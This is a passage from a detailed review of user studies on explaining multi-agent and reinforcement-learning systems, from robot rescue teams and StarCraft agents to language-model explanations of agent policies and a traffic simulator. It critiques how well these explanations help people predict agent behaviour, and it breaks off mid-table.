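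Participants also get credit for simply repeating the uncertainty stated in the text. Operators must act on that uncertainty, for example by sending another robot or waiting, and the experiment did not test whether "may" statements lead to better decisions.

### Does it help people to know what is uncertain?

Studies of people who supervise vehicles with the help of an AI adviser come closer to testing decisions, and their results are mixed. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), people defended a base with a team of unmanned vehicles while an agent suggested plans. They performed better when the agent also displayed its reasoning, or its reasoning and the uncertainties in its plans, and they did not find the work significantly more demanding, but they took longer to respond. Boggess and colleagues found no such delay, but their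 study of 21 people could easily have missed a modest one, and their participants read a short text and did not have to defend a base.

*Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) reports on two studies in which transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but showing uncertainty had potentially negative effects on usability and trust. The robot experiment found the opposite effect on trust, but there the uncertainty came together with better information about cooperation.

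Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested explanations and confidence ratings separately. They had 131 students choose the better of two vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations of how the adviser reached its recommendation made people more accurate and faster. About half the participants also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, which made no overall difference. When the adviser was less confident, these participants rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and they decided more slowly.

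A "may" statement names the task that is in doubt, so the reader can check it. That is a reason to expect it to be more useful than a confidence label, provided that the doubt is about the right task. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an exploratory study in which 210 people judged an AI partner in a puzzle task. The partner's hedging changed how confident it seemed and what people decided, but it helped only when it was accurately targeted. Relying on the AI model's own imperfect estimates of its uncertainty could do more harm than good. The "may" about the blocked fire, which described something impossible, is the same kind of misplaced hedge, although the puzzle involved one partner and not a team.

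People also differ in how they read words for probability. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person taking "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%. Because of such differences, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ways of attaching numbers to these words in *Verbal probabilities*, a study with 924 participants. "May" is vaguer than "likely", since it covers anything from a rare exception to an almost certain event. The robot summaries came with frequencies, but the "may" statements in the written answers did not. The program could probably add them, because it runs the team in simulation, where it can easily keep a common clock and count how often the fire came first.

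### From four robots to nine

The computational tests used much larger problems than the one participants saw, which had four robots and four tasks. The table gives the length of the answers to "when" questions in the largest version of each environment, based on 100 runs. The program produced all of these answers in under a second.

| Environment | Agents | Tasks | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Conditions with the older method |
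|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Food gathering | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Opening doors for each other | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The new answers are much shorter than the old ones, but the warehouse answer would be useless to a person because it lists 153 things that may need to happen and none that must. The warehouse has only four robots, as in the user study, so the number of tasks and how independently the robots work can matter more than team size.

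The summaries have a similar problem. For the search-and-rescue mission with nine robots, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. The user study's display shows the three most common plans, which would cover only 3% of those runs, and the red border would go to an arbitrary one. Boggess and colleagues point out that the 100 diagrams have only six different numbers of arrows, but two diagrams with the same number can differ in which robots do which tasks and in what order.

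They also compare the size of the summaries. A diagram for this mission has 8 points and the flowcharts have 534, but the diagram covers one run while the flowcharts cover 100. Diagrams for all 100 runs would have about 800 points.

Boggess and colleagues suggest letting users limit a summary to nearby robots or to the tasks they care about. This would shorten the summary, but users would need to know which robots and tasks matter, and that is part of what they want to learn from the explanation. Boggess also proposed having a language model condense long explanations, but noted that the model might alter important details. The same overview mentions a separate user study in which summaries of this kind, shown in augmented reality, improved performance and satisfaction, but it gives no figures.

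## Strategy games: predicting one agent, with and without explanations

The search-and-rescue experiments only compared explanations with each other, so they don't show how well people would have predicted the robots without explanations. Studies of games partly address this because some of their participants received no explanations. However, these studies used a single learned player, not a team, and most participants only watched it, unlike those in the Minecraft experiments.

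### One decision, two kinds of explanation

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested 124 university students who had never taken an AI course. The students watched an agent control a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants. For each of its 14 decisions, the agent had to attack an object in one quadrant. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to friendly objects.

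On the first map, the agent could attack a large enemy fort, a small enemy fort or either of two friendly objects. The large fort might bring more points, but the small one would do less damage to the tank, so it could survive longer. For each option, the agent's neural networks estimated the points it would collect from then on. The estimates were 31, −28, −284 and −313, and the agent attacked the quadrant with the highest, 31.

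Reward bars show what each estimate consists of. The agent had learned a separate estimate for each of six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts or destruction of friendly ones, and the total is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. With four actions and six types, the screen showed 24 bars, and a viewer could compare the gains and losses behind 31 with those behind −28.

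Saliency maps show which features of the game map an estimate depends on. A program changes one property of one object, for example turning an enemy fort into a friendly one or altering its health by 30%, and runs the networks again. The more the estimate changes, the brighter the object appears. Brightness doesn't show the direction of the change, so a viewer who sees a bright spot on a fort's health can't tell whether the agent favours healthy forts or weak ones.

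The control group saw only the game, the score and the agent's choices. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At each decision, people clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack before seeing its choice and any explanation. They therefore had to apply what they had learned to a new map, which is harder than answering with the explanation for that decision on the screen.

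### Better descriptions, but not better predictions

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent worked. The researchers gave up to 25% for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies and not friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published variance table implies a gap of about 23 percentage points, or a d of about 0.7, though the paper reports neither figure. People who saw only one explanation did not score significantly higher than the control group.

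Some of that gain may come from participants repeating what the explanations showed them. The tutorial described the reward bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, and a quarter of the marks were for writing that the agent maximises its score. The four ideas also described what the designers wanted the agent to do, which it didn't always do. At the sixth decision, for example, it attacked the enemy with the lowest health, so someone could earn full marks for the description and still predict that decision wrongly.

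Reward bars did help some people find a flaw in the agent. During training, the agent had sometimes fired at random and hit friends, so its estimates included heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen reward bars. In two other games, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also found that reward bars improved people's judgement of what an agent prefers. Adding video summaries of the agent's behaviour did not improve it further.

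In the prediction task, no group did best throughout. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Situation | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy choices | 2, 3, 5, 13 | At least 75% of the control group were right |
| Too much to consider | 6, 9, 11 | The control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst |
| An enemy tank on the map | 3, 4, 7 | People with reward bars did better |
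| Agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest enemy | 10, 12 | No group beat guessing |

The tank decisions are the clearest evidence that reward bars help. Many people expected the agent to defend a friendly city from an enemy tank, but none of its six reward types covered enemy tanks, and it ignored them unless there was no other enemy to attack. Even so, only 19 people predicted the fourth decision correctly, including about 13 of the 62 who saw reward bars. That is 21% of those who saw the bars and 10% of everyone else, both below what guessing would achieve.

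With 14 decisions and four groups, each group will do best on some decisions by luck. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same predictions, giving partial credit for near misses. One measure is the difference between the agent's estimates for its own choice and for the participant's choice. On the first map, this difference is 31 − (−28) = 59 points for the second-best quadrant and 315 for the third-best. The four groups did not differ significantly on this measure (p = 0.87) or on one that used only the ranking of the options (p = 0.59).

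Koujalgi and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 86 people and a four-in-a-row game on a 36-square board. Seven groups saw different combinations of three displays of the agent's scores, and an eighth saw none. Only 10, 3, 3 and 80 people got the four predictions right, respectively, so most questions were too hard or too easy to separate the groups. With partial credit, the groups differed only on the first prediction, where people who saw one particular pair of displays chose worse squares than the rest (p = 0.042). One such result among four predictions could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more explanation helps.

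### What the combined explanation cost

On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people who saw reward bars reported more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), a medium-sized difference. Anderson and colleagues left the control group out of this comparison to measure the demands of the explanations and not of the game. The test therefore doesn't show how much effort explanations add compared with watching without them.

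The group with both explanations took the longest to decide. It also reported more time pressure than the researchers predicted by adding the increases from the bars and the maps (p = 0.015). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the p-value is one-sided and the test treats the predicted level as exact, although it comes from the averages of three other groups. If all four groups varied by similar amounts, allowing for the uncertainty in those averages would roughly double the standard error, and the difference would no longer be significant (this check is not from the paper). The group also had more to read than the other two explanation groups combined, because it could open saliency maps for every bar, whereas the saliency group saw a single row.

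Reward bars also changed what people paid attention to. When people with only the bars justified their predictions, they mentioned the current state of the game at 9.1 of the 14 decisions on average, compared with 11.6 in the control group. About 3.5 times each, they instead imagined what the next set of bars would look like. On an unfamiliar map, the health and position of the objects were often more useful than a guess about the bars, which may be why these people described the agent better but didn't predict it better.

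### "Why not" answers in StarCraft II

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) found a clearer benefit for prediction. The 120 participants, recruited online, watched an agent play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent could only build supply depots, build barracks, train soldiers or attack.

The explanations come from a causal diagram that the researchers drew by hand. In the diagram, supply depots and barracks lead to more soldiers, and soldiers lead to destroyed enemy units and buildings. A program learns the strength of these links while the agent trains. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. The program compares the number of depots the agent has, one, with the best number according to its equations, three. The resulting explanation is that building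 a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

There were four groups of 30 people. One received these causal answers, another received a more detailed version, and a third was told which variable an action was likely to increase. The fourth watched the game without explanations. Participants watched five clips, during which they could ask questions, then watched eight new ones and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, so the maximum was 16.

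The average scores were 10.9 with causal answers, 10.2 with the detailed version, 9.0 with the variable statements and 8.5 without explanations. Only the simpler causal answers did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the variable statements (p = 0.034). The scores hardly changed when "I don't know" counted as zero, so few people can have chosen it. People therefore got about 5.4 of 8 predictions right with causal answers and 4.2 without explanations. The gain of 2.4 points has a 95% interval from 0.5 to 4.3, or about 0.25 to 2 more correct predictions.

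The baseline was variable statements from an earlier method. People did no better with them than with no explanation (p = 0.93), though they don't seem to have done worse either.

People rated causal answers significantly higher than the variable statements for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, but significantly higher than no explanation only for sufficient detail. People given causal answers predicted the agent better than the other groups did, but they did not report understanding it significantly better or trusting it significantly more. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

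The answers may have taught people how StarCraft works rather than how this agent chooses, because the diagram contains the researchers' knowledge of the game. The follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations model the environment, so they explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. Adding a group that received only the diagram would have tested how much this matters.

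### How people explain an agent themselves

In the follow-up, researchers first examined how people explain an agent in their own words. Thirty participants watched the StarCraft agent with causal answers, variable statements or no explanations. Each then made eight predictions and explained each one in writing. The researchers labelled the ideas in these 240 texts. Actions and features of the game were the most common, and references to the future came third. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Causal reasoning also appeared in the texts of people who had received no explanations.

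The researchers concluded that a good explanation should name the later action that the current one makes possible. Their new program predicts this action with a neural network and gives answers such as "train soldiers to enable an attack". It takes its reasons from a decision tree trained to copy the agent's choices, so its answers are closer to the agent's policy than the earlier ones.

Ninety people then tried three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation, and answered four questions per scenario. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing among the three available actions would score 33%.

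| Scenario | No explanation | Causal answers | Answers that name the enabled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy base | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Build together with the agent | 46 | 50 | 81 |

The original causal answers beat no explanation only in the first scenario, and whether that difference was significant depends on the test. The p-value was 0.019 in a test that treated every answer as independent and 0.056 in one based on people's scores. The new answers were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the causal answers only in the building task.

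*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), a later study with a simpler task, also found that explanations improved predictions. In it, 81 people predicted whether an agent on a grid would go up or down around some obstacles. The experimenters arranged for everyone's first prediction to be wrong, so that people had to revise their picture of the agent. With explanations that named the dangerous objects on the rejected route, 86% got both later predictions right, compared with 55% without explanations. The figures were 63% with a heat map and 67% with a comparison of expected rewards, and neither differed significantly from the result for the named-object explanations or for no explanation. The paper reports three degrees of freedom, but its test statistic reaches p < 0.05 only with one. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large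 Language Models* (2025) also reports better predictions with explanations than without.

### From one agent to a team

People without explanations in these studies usually did better than guessing, because they learned by watching or reasoned from the game itself. People watching a team of robots would probably learn something too. The groups given explanations did modestly better than those without. In the follow-up, the gains ranged from 4 to 35 percentage points. In the search-and-rescue study, filtered answers beat unfiltered ones by about 48 points. These results are not strictly comparable, because the unfiltered answers were a poor baseline and the search-and-rescue participants could read the explanation while they answered.

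The displays are harder to transfer to teams. With one agent, four actions and six reward types produced 24 bars, and participants already struggled with the bars and their maps. A centralised policy for three such agents would have 4³ = 64 joint actions and need 384 bars. Decentralised agents would need only 72 bars, but each agent's estimates would depend on what its teammates do, and bars for a shared reward wouldn't show which agent earned it.

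Scoring also gets harder. A random guess about a joint action would be right one time in 64, so a study of teams could have the same problem as the board game, where almost nobody predicted the harder moves. Partial credit would help, but it needs a value for every option. Decentralised agents may have values only for their own actions, and these don't measure how bad it is to predict the right robots doing the wrong task.

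The building task comes closest to teamwork. The map had one area for the agent and one for the participant, and the structures they built had to lead to a special unit that the participant then moved to a base. Participants said what they themselves would do next instead of predicting the agent's actions. Explanations that named the next action helped most in this task, probably because a partner has to know which steps depend on which. The rescue robots depend on one another in a similar way. But only one of the two partners in the building task was an AI, so participants didn't have to predict how several agents would coordinate.

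## StarCraft squads: faithful explanations that nobody was asked to use

In the StarCraft studies above, the AI was a single player that gave orders such as "build barracks". In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) explained a squad of four siege tanks, each acting on its own partial view. Their program condenses thousands of the squad's moves into a short script. To check the script, they had the tanks follow it, and the tanks won almost as often as before. They also asked 31 people to rate scripts, but not to use them.

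*Benchmarking MARL on Long Horizon Sequential Multi-Objective Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of battle. Each tank can move in four directions, attack or stop, and the squad has at most 50 decisions per game. The game's built-in controller runs four enemy tanks, which guard a target position and attack when the squad comes close. The squad wins when all its surviving tanks reach the target.

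### How a program writes the script

Wai and colleagues trained the squad until it won more than 90% of its games, then recorded 1,000 games with learning switched off. Their program processes the recordings in five steps.

1. It stores what the tanks did at each moment as an event, and merges similar events. This reduced 37,647 events to 8,012.
2. It merges games in which similar events follow each other in a similar order. This left 48 typical games, each with a label for its result.
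3. It cuts a typical game into intervals, here of three time steps each, and averages the events in each interval to find the main actions.
4. It keeps an action only if at least two tanks take it in the same interval.
5. It joins neighbouring intervals that have the same actions.

One winning strategy came out like this:

| Time steps | Moves | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | West | Away from enemies |
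| 4–6 | South and north | Spread out |
| 7–9 | West | Away from enemies |
| 10–12 | East | Advance |
| 13–30 | Attack enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn | Focus fire, with several tanks shooting at one enemy |

The program can't have worked out the interpretations from its own records, which contain each tank's identity and actions, the time and the result of the game, but no positions. Nothing in them shows that the enemies are to the east. The researchers probably added the right-hand column themselves, and they list adding information about the situation as future work. For a longer mission of 254 steps, the program produced 26 lines of compass directions and attacks, which the paper prints without interpretations.

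### The tanks follow the script

In the fidelity test, the tanks followed the script instead of their learned policies. Wai and colleagues ran 10,000 games with the full script and did the same with three altered versions.

| What the tanks followed | Games won |
|---|---|
| Learned policies | 93.7% |
| Full script | 93.2% |
| "South and north" at step 4 changed to "west and north" | 88.1% |
| "West" at step 8 changed to "north and west" | 69.9% |
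| Spreading moves removed | 19.8% |

The script won 93% of its games, or 99.5% as many as the learned policies did. The paper's abstract understates this result by reporting it as 93% of the original performance.

This is good evidence that the script contains enough to win. If the program had produced a neat script that had little to do with the squad's tactics, the tanks would probably have lost most of their games, as they did without the spreading moves.

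The altered versions show less about the learned policies. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test, in which researchers remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. They can also remove the parts marked as unimportant, which should make little difference. Here the researchers altered the script and not the agents' behaviour, so the results show that the script depends on spreading out, but the learned squad might have another way to win.

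A fixed script can also win because the game is predictable. Units that start in the same place against the same opponent can largely repeat one sequence of actions. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested this on an older set of StarCraft battles by training policies that saw only the time step and the identity of the unit they controlled. These policies did worse overall than policies with full observations, but they won as often on several maps and failed to learn anything good on only four.

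The four-tank game seems to be of this kind, because Wai and colleagues list its randomness as low. They also applied their program to two tasks with randomly placed objects, including balancing a ball on a shared platform, but report no execution test for those.

It is also unclear how the tanks win. Under the rules Geng and colleagues describe, they must reach a target whose location varies from game to game, but the published script ends with the last attack. The tested game may have had a simpler rule for winning, or something outside the script may have steered the tanks to the target.

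### Equal win rates and different choices

Two squads can win equally often while making different choices. Suppose the learned squad attacked enemy 1 first in half of its games and enemy 2 first in the other half. A script that always starts with enemy 1 might still win 93% of the time, but an operator who used it to predict the learned squad's first target would be wrong half the time. Wai and colleagues don't report how often the script's moves match those of the learned policies.

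Other researchers measure exactly that. *ReShap* (2026) and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), which both explain single agents in games, define fidelity as the share of situations in which the simplified policy and the original choose the same action:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 𝟙{π_simple(s) = π_original(s)}

Here S is the set of situations tested, and each situation s counts as 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds a similar idea into training, so that the program is rewarded both for agreeing with the original policy and for playing well.

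For a team, the score depends on whether matches are counted for each tank or for the whole squad. If a script matched each of four tanks 90% of the time and the mismatches were independent, it would match the whole squad only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time.

Counting matches has its own weakness, because it gives every step the same weight. The spreading moves are 3 of the script's 30 steps, so a version that differed from the full script only in those steps would match it 90% of the time. Yet the execution test suggests that this version could lose most of its games. To predict the squad, an operator needs a script that matches the squad's choices, especially the few that decide the game.

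Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar mismatch in a simpler setting. A neural network that predicted medical insurance costs accounted for 87% of the variation in real costs, and a linear formula fitted to the same data accounted for 78%. A second linear formula, fitted to copy the network, accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in real costs, so it lost the network's advantage over a simple formula.

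### Situations that the script doesn't cover

The script gives the timing of actions but not the conditions for them. At step 16 it calls for an attack on enemy 4, even if enemy 1 has survived or two of the squad's own tanks are gone. The learned policies respond to what the tanks see, so they may act differently in such a game. The "when" answers about the rescue robots were more useful here because they described the situation in which a robot acts. The script also describes a win, so it doesn't help an operator with the roughly 6% of games the squad loses.

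A high fidelity score in ordinary situations does not guarantee a high score in unusual ones. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, a neural network learned to predict house prices from homes in the middle 80% of the income range, and a linear formula was fitted to copy its predictions. Within that range, the fidelity score was about 0.65, where 1 is a perfect copy. It fell to 0.29 for the tenth of homes with the lowest incomes. For the highest tenth it stayed at about 0.65, but there the formula predicted prices better than the network did, a change the score did not reflect.

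### Scripts that nobody could read

A complete log of one winning game, listing 120 moves for four tanks over 30 steps, would probably also do well in the execution test. A copy of the neural networks would do as well as the original. Neither would help a person, so a good result doesn't show whether an explanation is readable.

The test also doesn't check the most readable part of the script. The tanks follow the instruction "west", so they would win just as often if the interpretation "away from enemies" were wrong. The script doesn't specify which tanks go south and which go north either. Someone had to decide that before the tanks could follow it, and an operator reading it would have to guess.

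### Why fidelity still matters

One strong reply is that an explanation must be faithful to deserve trust, even if fidelity isn't enough by itself. If an explanation doesn't match how the agents behave, the people who understand it best will make the most confident mistakes. Something like this probably happened in the 2023 rescue study, where people given the adapted explanations scored worse than they would have by guessing.

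*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems, distinguishes faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, from plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. It argues that confusing the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when there are legal consequences. On this view, Wai and colleagues were right to check their script against the game before showing it to anyone.

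The reply is right about the order of the tests, but fidelity is better understood as an upper limit on how well an explanation alone lets people predict the agents than as a threshold it must pass. If an explanation matches the agents 80% of the time, someone who applies it perfectly and knows nothing else will predict them correctly 80% of the time. That could still be far better than guessing. Most readers will do worse, and only a test on people can show by how much.

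Such a test has to ask about the agent's own actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* reports a study in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning instead had to infer the action chosen by the decision tree that served as the explanation. If people were right about such a tree 90% of the time, and the tree matched the original agent 80% of the time, they could be right about the agent as little as 70% of the time.

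### What the 31 viewers did

Wai and colleagues recruited 31 people who varied in age and in experience with strategy games. In an online survey of about half an hour, each person watched ten games, five from the four-tank battle and five from the longer mission. They watched each game first without an explanation and then again with one. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with six statements, two each on clarity, usefulness and satisfaction.

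For the short battle, the median ratings were 3.9 for clarity and 3.8 for the other two. For the longer, 254-step mission, they were 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8. People more or less agreed that the explanations were good, and they liked those for the longer mission as much as those for the short battle.

Viewers were in no position to judge some of the statements. One was that the explanation "contains accurate information", but viewers could check this only against the game they had just watched, not against the squad's policies. Another was that they could trust and rely on the explanations, but the survey included no task that used them. The study tested no rival explanation, and the paper reports no ratings for the viewings without explanations, so the same people might have given any clearly written caption a 3.8. Whether ratings track understanding at all is a separate question.

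The study could have tested prediction with only a small change. Each person watched five games of the same battle with explanations. The researchers could have stopped the fifth game just before the first shot and asked which enemy the tanks would attack. A random guess would be right one time in four. A control group could have watched the same games without explanations.

The study followed an earlier one with the same gap, *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024). In it, Wai, Geng and colleagues also showed people games with and without explanations and asked the same number of questions. They report 86.67% agreement on the quality of the explanations for the short battle and 83.33% for the longer mission, but not the number of participants.

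The 87% and 83% seem to be the shares of items on which the ratings passed a threshold, and probably not the shares of people who were satisfied. Each mission had 30 items (six questions about each of five games), and 26/30 and 25/30 round to 86.67% and 83.33%. This interpretation is not from the paper.

### Path-finding robots and raw logs

*maPO* (Muppasani, Dey and colleagues, 2026) shares the problem, though it studies a different kind of team. It explains how planning programs route several robots across a grid without collisions. The system stores the planner's log as a network of linked facts about robots, collisions and route changes. To answer a question, such as why one robot had to wait, it looks up the relevant facts and puts them into ready-made sentences. Because these sentences come from the planner's own records, they are likely to be accurate about what happened.

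The 28 participants were computer science students and faculty. They saw six questions about three teams, with two, three and seven robots. For each question, they picked the clearer answer from an extract of the raw log and the generated explanation, and they rated the clarity of the explanation.

Participants preferred the generated explanation in 159 of 167 choices, or 95%, and gave it an average clarity of 4.4 out of 5. The weakest result was for a summary of the whole team's plan, which 86% preferred to the log and which scored 4.0 for clarity. Everyone preferred the generated explanation of why one of the seven robots waited so long.

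The log was a weak baseline because it consists of lists of coordinates and successive versions of plans. Muppasani and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that users would otherwise have only the log, which is reasonable for showing that the system improves on current practice. But people rated the clarity of only the generated text, so their ratings can't show whether it was clearer than even the log.

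The researchers also applied standard readability formulas to 18 explanations, which scored as very easy to read. These formulas use the length of words and sentences, so a false explanation would score as well as a true one. The researchers could have measured whether participants understood the plans by having them answer the survey's six questions, which had known answers. Instead, participants only said which text would be clearer for answering each question.

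## Explanations written by language models

The written answers about rescue robots and route planning came from templates, so they could contain only what a programmer had planned for. A language model, a program such as GPT-4 that writes text in reply to a prompt, can turn the same records into ordinary prose and add what the agent seems to be trying to do. It can also hallucinate, or present false statements as facts. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, 29 people used a language model's explanations to predict an agent's next move.

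### From a policy to a paragraph

The participants watched two agents, an engineer and a medic, play a game with 20 rooms. The engineer removed rubble, which could hide victims, and the medic rescued the victims. The agents followed hand-written rules for one of three strategies. "Search" agents explored every room before clearing rubble or rescuing anyone, "rescue" agents cleared rubble and rescued victims as they found them, and "fixed" agents walked a set route and ignored both.

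The method works with any agent because it needs only recordings of situations and actions. It has three steps.

1. A program trains a decision tree to copy the agent. The agent and the tree both play the game, the program records what the agent does in the situations that come up, and it retrains the tree on the growing collection. The tree's own games matter because a tree that makes small mistakes ends up in situations that the agent alone would rarely reach.
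2. To explain a move, the program follows the tree from its first test to the end point that fits the current situation. The tests along the way form the decision path.
3. The program converts the path to text and puts it in a prompt with the rules of the game and three sample explanations by a human expert. The language model then writes its own explanation.

One sample path has 32 lines, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", and most of them only rule something out. The expert explains the path in two sentences, saying that the engineer is moving east because there is rubble two rooms away and that it seems to be looking for rubble to remove.

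Without the path, GPT-4 tends to describe any agent in a rescue game as rescuing. The researchers tested this on 20 moves by search agents that rescue agents could also have made. GPT-4 named the right strategy for 90% of these moves when it received the path, and for none of them when it received recorded moves instead or only the current situation.

The tree chose the same action as the agent in 83% to 100% of situations, depending on the agent and its strategy. The program writes an explanation only when the two agree, so participants never read one based on a branch that led to a different action. But an operator would get no explanation for up to 17% of moves.

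### Predicting the next move

In each prediction question, participants watched an animated clip and picked the agent's next move. They then read one explanation, marked any factual errors in it, and picked again. Every question was about one agent, so participants never had to predict what the medic and the engineer would do together.

The explanations came from four sources: a language model given the decision path, a language model given recorded moves, the decision path as a plain list, and a human expert. The table compares the first with the alternatives. An odds ratio above 1 means that people were more often right with the first. If people got half of their predictions right without explanations, an odds ratio of 14.15 would mean they got 93% right with them.

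| Path explanations compared with | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14.15 | below 0.001 |
| Language model with recorded moves | 18.14 | below 0.001 |
| Decision path as a plain list | 4.01 | 0.006 |
| Human expert | not reported | 0.455 |

These labels come from the paper's appendix. The main text attaches the same three odds ratios to different comparisons, and gives 4.01 for the comparison with no explanation. The appendix is probably right. Participants made a prediction without help before every explanation, so the comparison with no explanation has the most data and should have the smallest standard error. The odds ratio with the smallest standard error is 14.15.

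If so, explanations from recorded moves were no better than no explanation. This also makes it unlikely that people improved just because they got a second try, since they got one with every source of explanation. The plain list probably helped somewhat, and the language model's rewording of it helped more.

The comparison with the human expert is less informative because the test uses only the 16 pairs of predictions in which one source led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. The p-value corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and only a split of 13 to 3 or wider would have been significant (these figures are not from the paper). The path explanations may be as good as the expert's, but 16 pairs are too few to establish that.

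The task was also fairly easy with a good explanation. Participants were instructed to predict the move from the explanation, and one that names the room the engineer is heading for almost states the answer. The StarCraft viewers, in contrast, had to apply what they had learned to new clips. The large gain here is therefore mostly evidence that the path explanations identified the agent's goal and that people could find it in them.

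### Preferences and hallucinations

Participants also saw pairs of explanations side by side and were asked which was more helpful. They preferred the path explanations to the plain list (p < 0.001). They had no significant preference between path explanations and those from recorded moves (p = 0.28), although they predicted far worse with the latter. They preferred the expert's explanations to the language model's (p < 0.001), although they did not predict significantly better with them. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the project, reported that people liked the language model's explanations at least as much as the expert's.

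In interviews, some participants acknowledged that an explanation based on recorded moves did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more. They argued that it could be valid for an agent with a different policy.

When an explanation actually contained hallucinations, the odds of a correct prediction did not change significantly in any of four comparisons (odds ratios 0.61 to 1.57). But the estimates are imprecise. In the comparison with no explanation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 (calculated from the published standard error), so hallucinations could have halved the odds or doubled them.

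People's beliefs about the explanation may have mattered more. They predicted worse when they thought they had spotted an error in it, though this was significant only in the comparison with the expert (odds ratio 0.18, p < 0.001). People who distrust a correct explanation may ignore it and guess.

The paper concludes that people can't reliably detect hallucinations, because the errors they marked were not significantly related to the real ones (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.61). But the confidence interval, about 0.3 to 10, is compatible with both no ability to detect them and a fairly good one. Participants also had little basis for judging the reasoning in the prediction questions, where the clip ended before the agent's later moves, so they marked only incorrect facts.

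A false detail about a distant room may not affect a prediction, but a mistake about the agent's strategy usually will. In one exception, GPT-4 was given recorded moves from a "fixed" agent and predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time, but never identified the reason for it. The agent mostly walked north and south, so GPT-4 could reach that accuracy by copying the pattern.

### Questioning a traffic simulator

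*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that explains the behaviour of up to five vehicles that react to one another. AXIS uses the theory that when people choose the cause of an event, they pick the factor that changes whether it happens across similar situations. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drinking more than the tree, because sober drivers on the same road don't crash.

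AXIS looks for such causes by having a language model send commands to a driving simulator. The commands can add or remove a vehicle, change what a vehicle does from a given moment, or look up what it was doing. Suppose a user asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. When the language model removes vehicle 1, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. When it keeps vehicle 1 and forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane, the drive becomes less safe and less efficient. It also looks up vehicle 2 and finds that it was only giving way. After up to ten rounds, the language model writes that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 cut in front of it and would have slowed it down.

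Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. For comparison, each model also explained the scenarios without the simulator. Correctness is a score from 1 to 5 for how well an explanation matches an expert's. Preference, also from 1 to 5, combines ratings of completeness, satisfaction, detail and trustworthiness. Each cell gives the score without the simulator, then the score with AXIS.

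| Language model | Correctness | Preference | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
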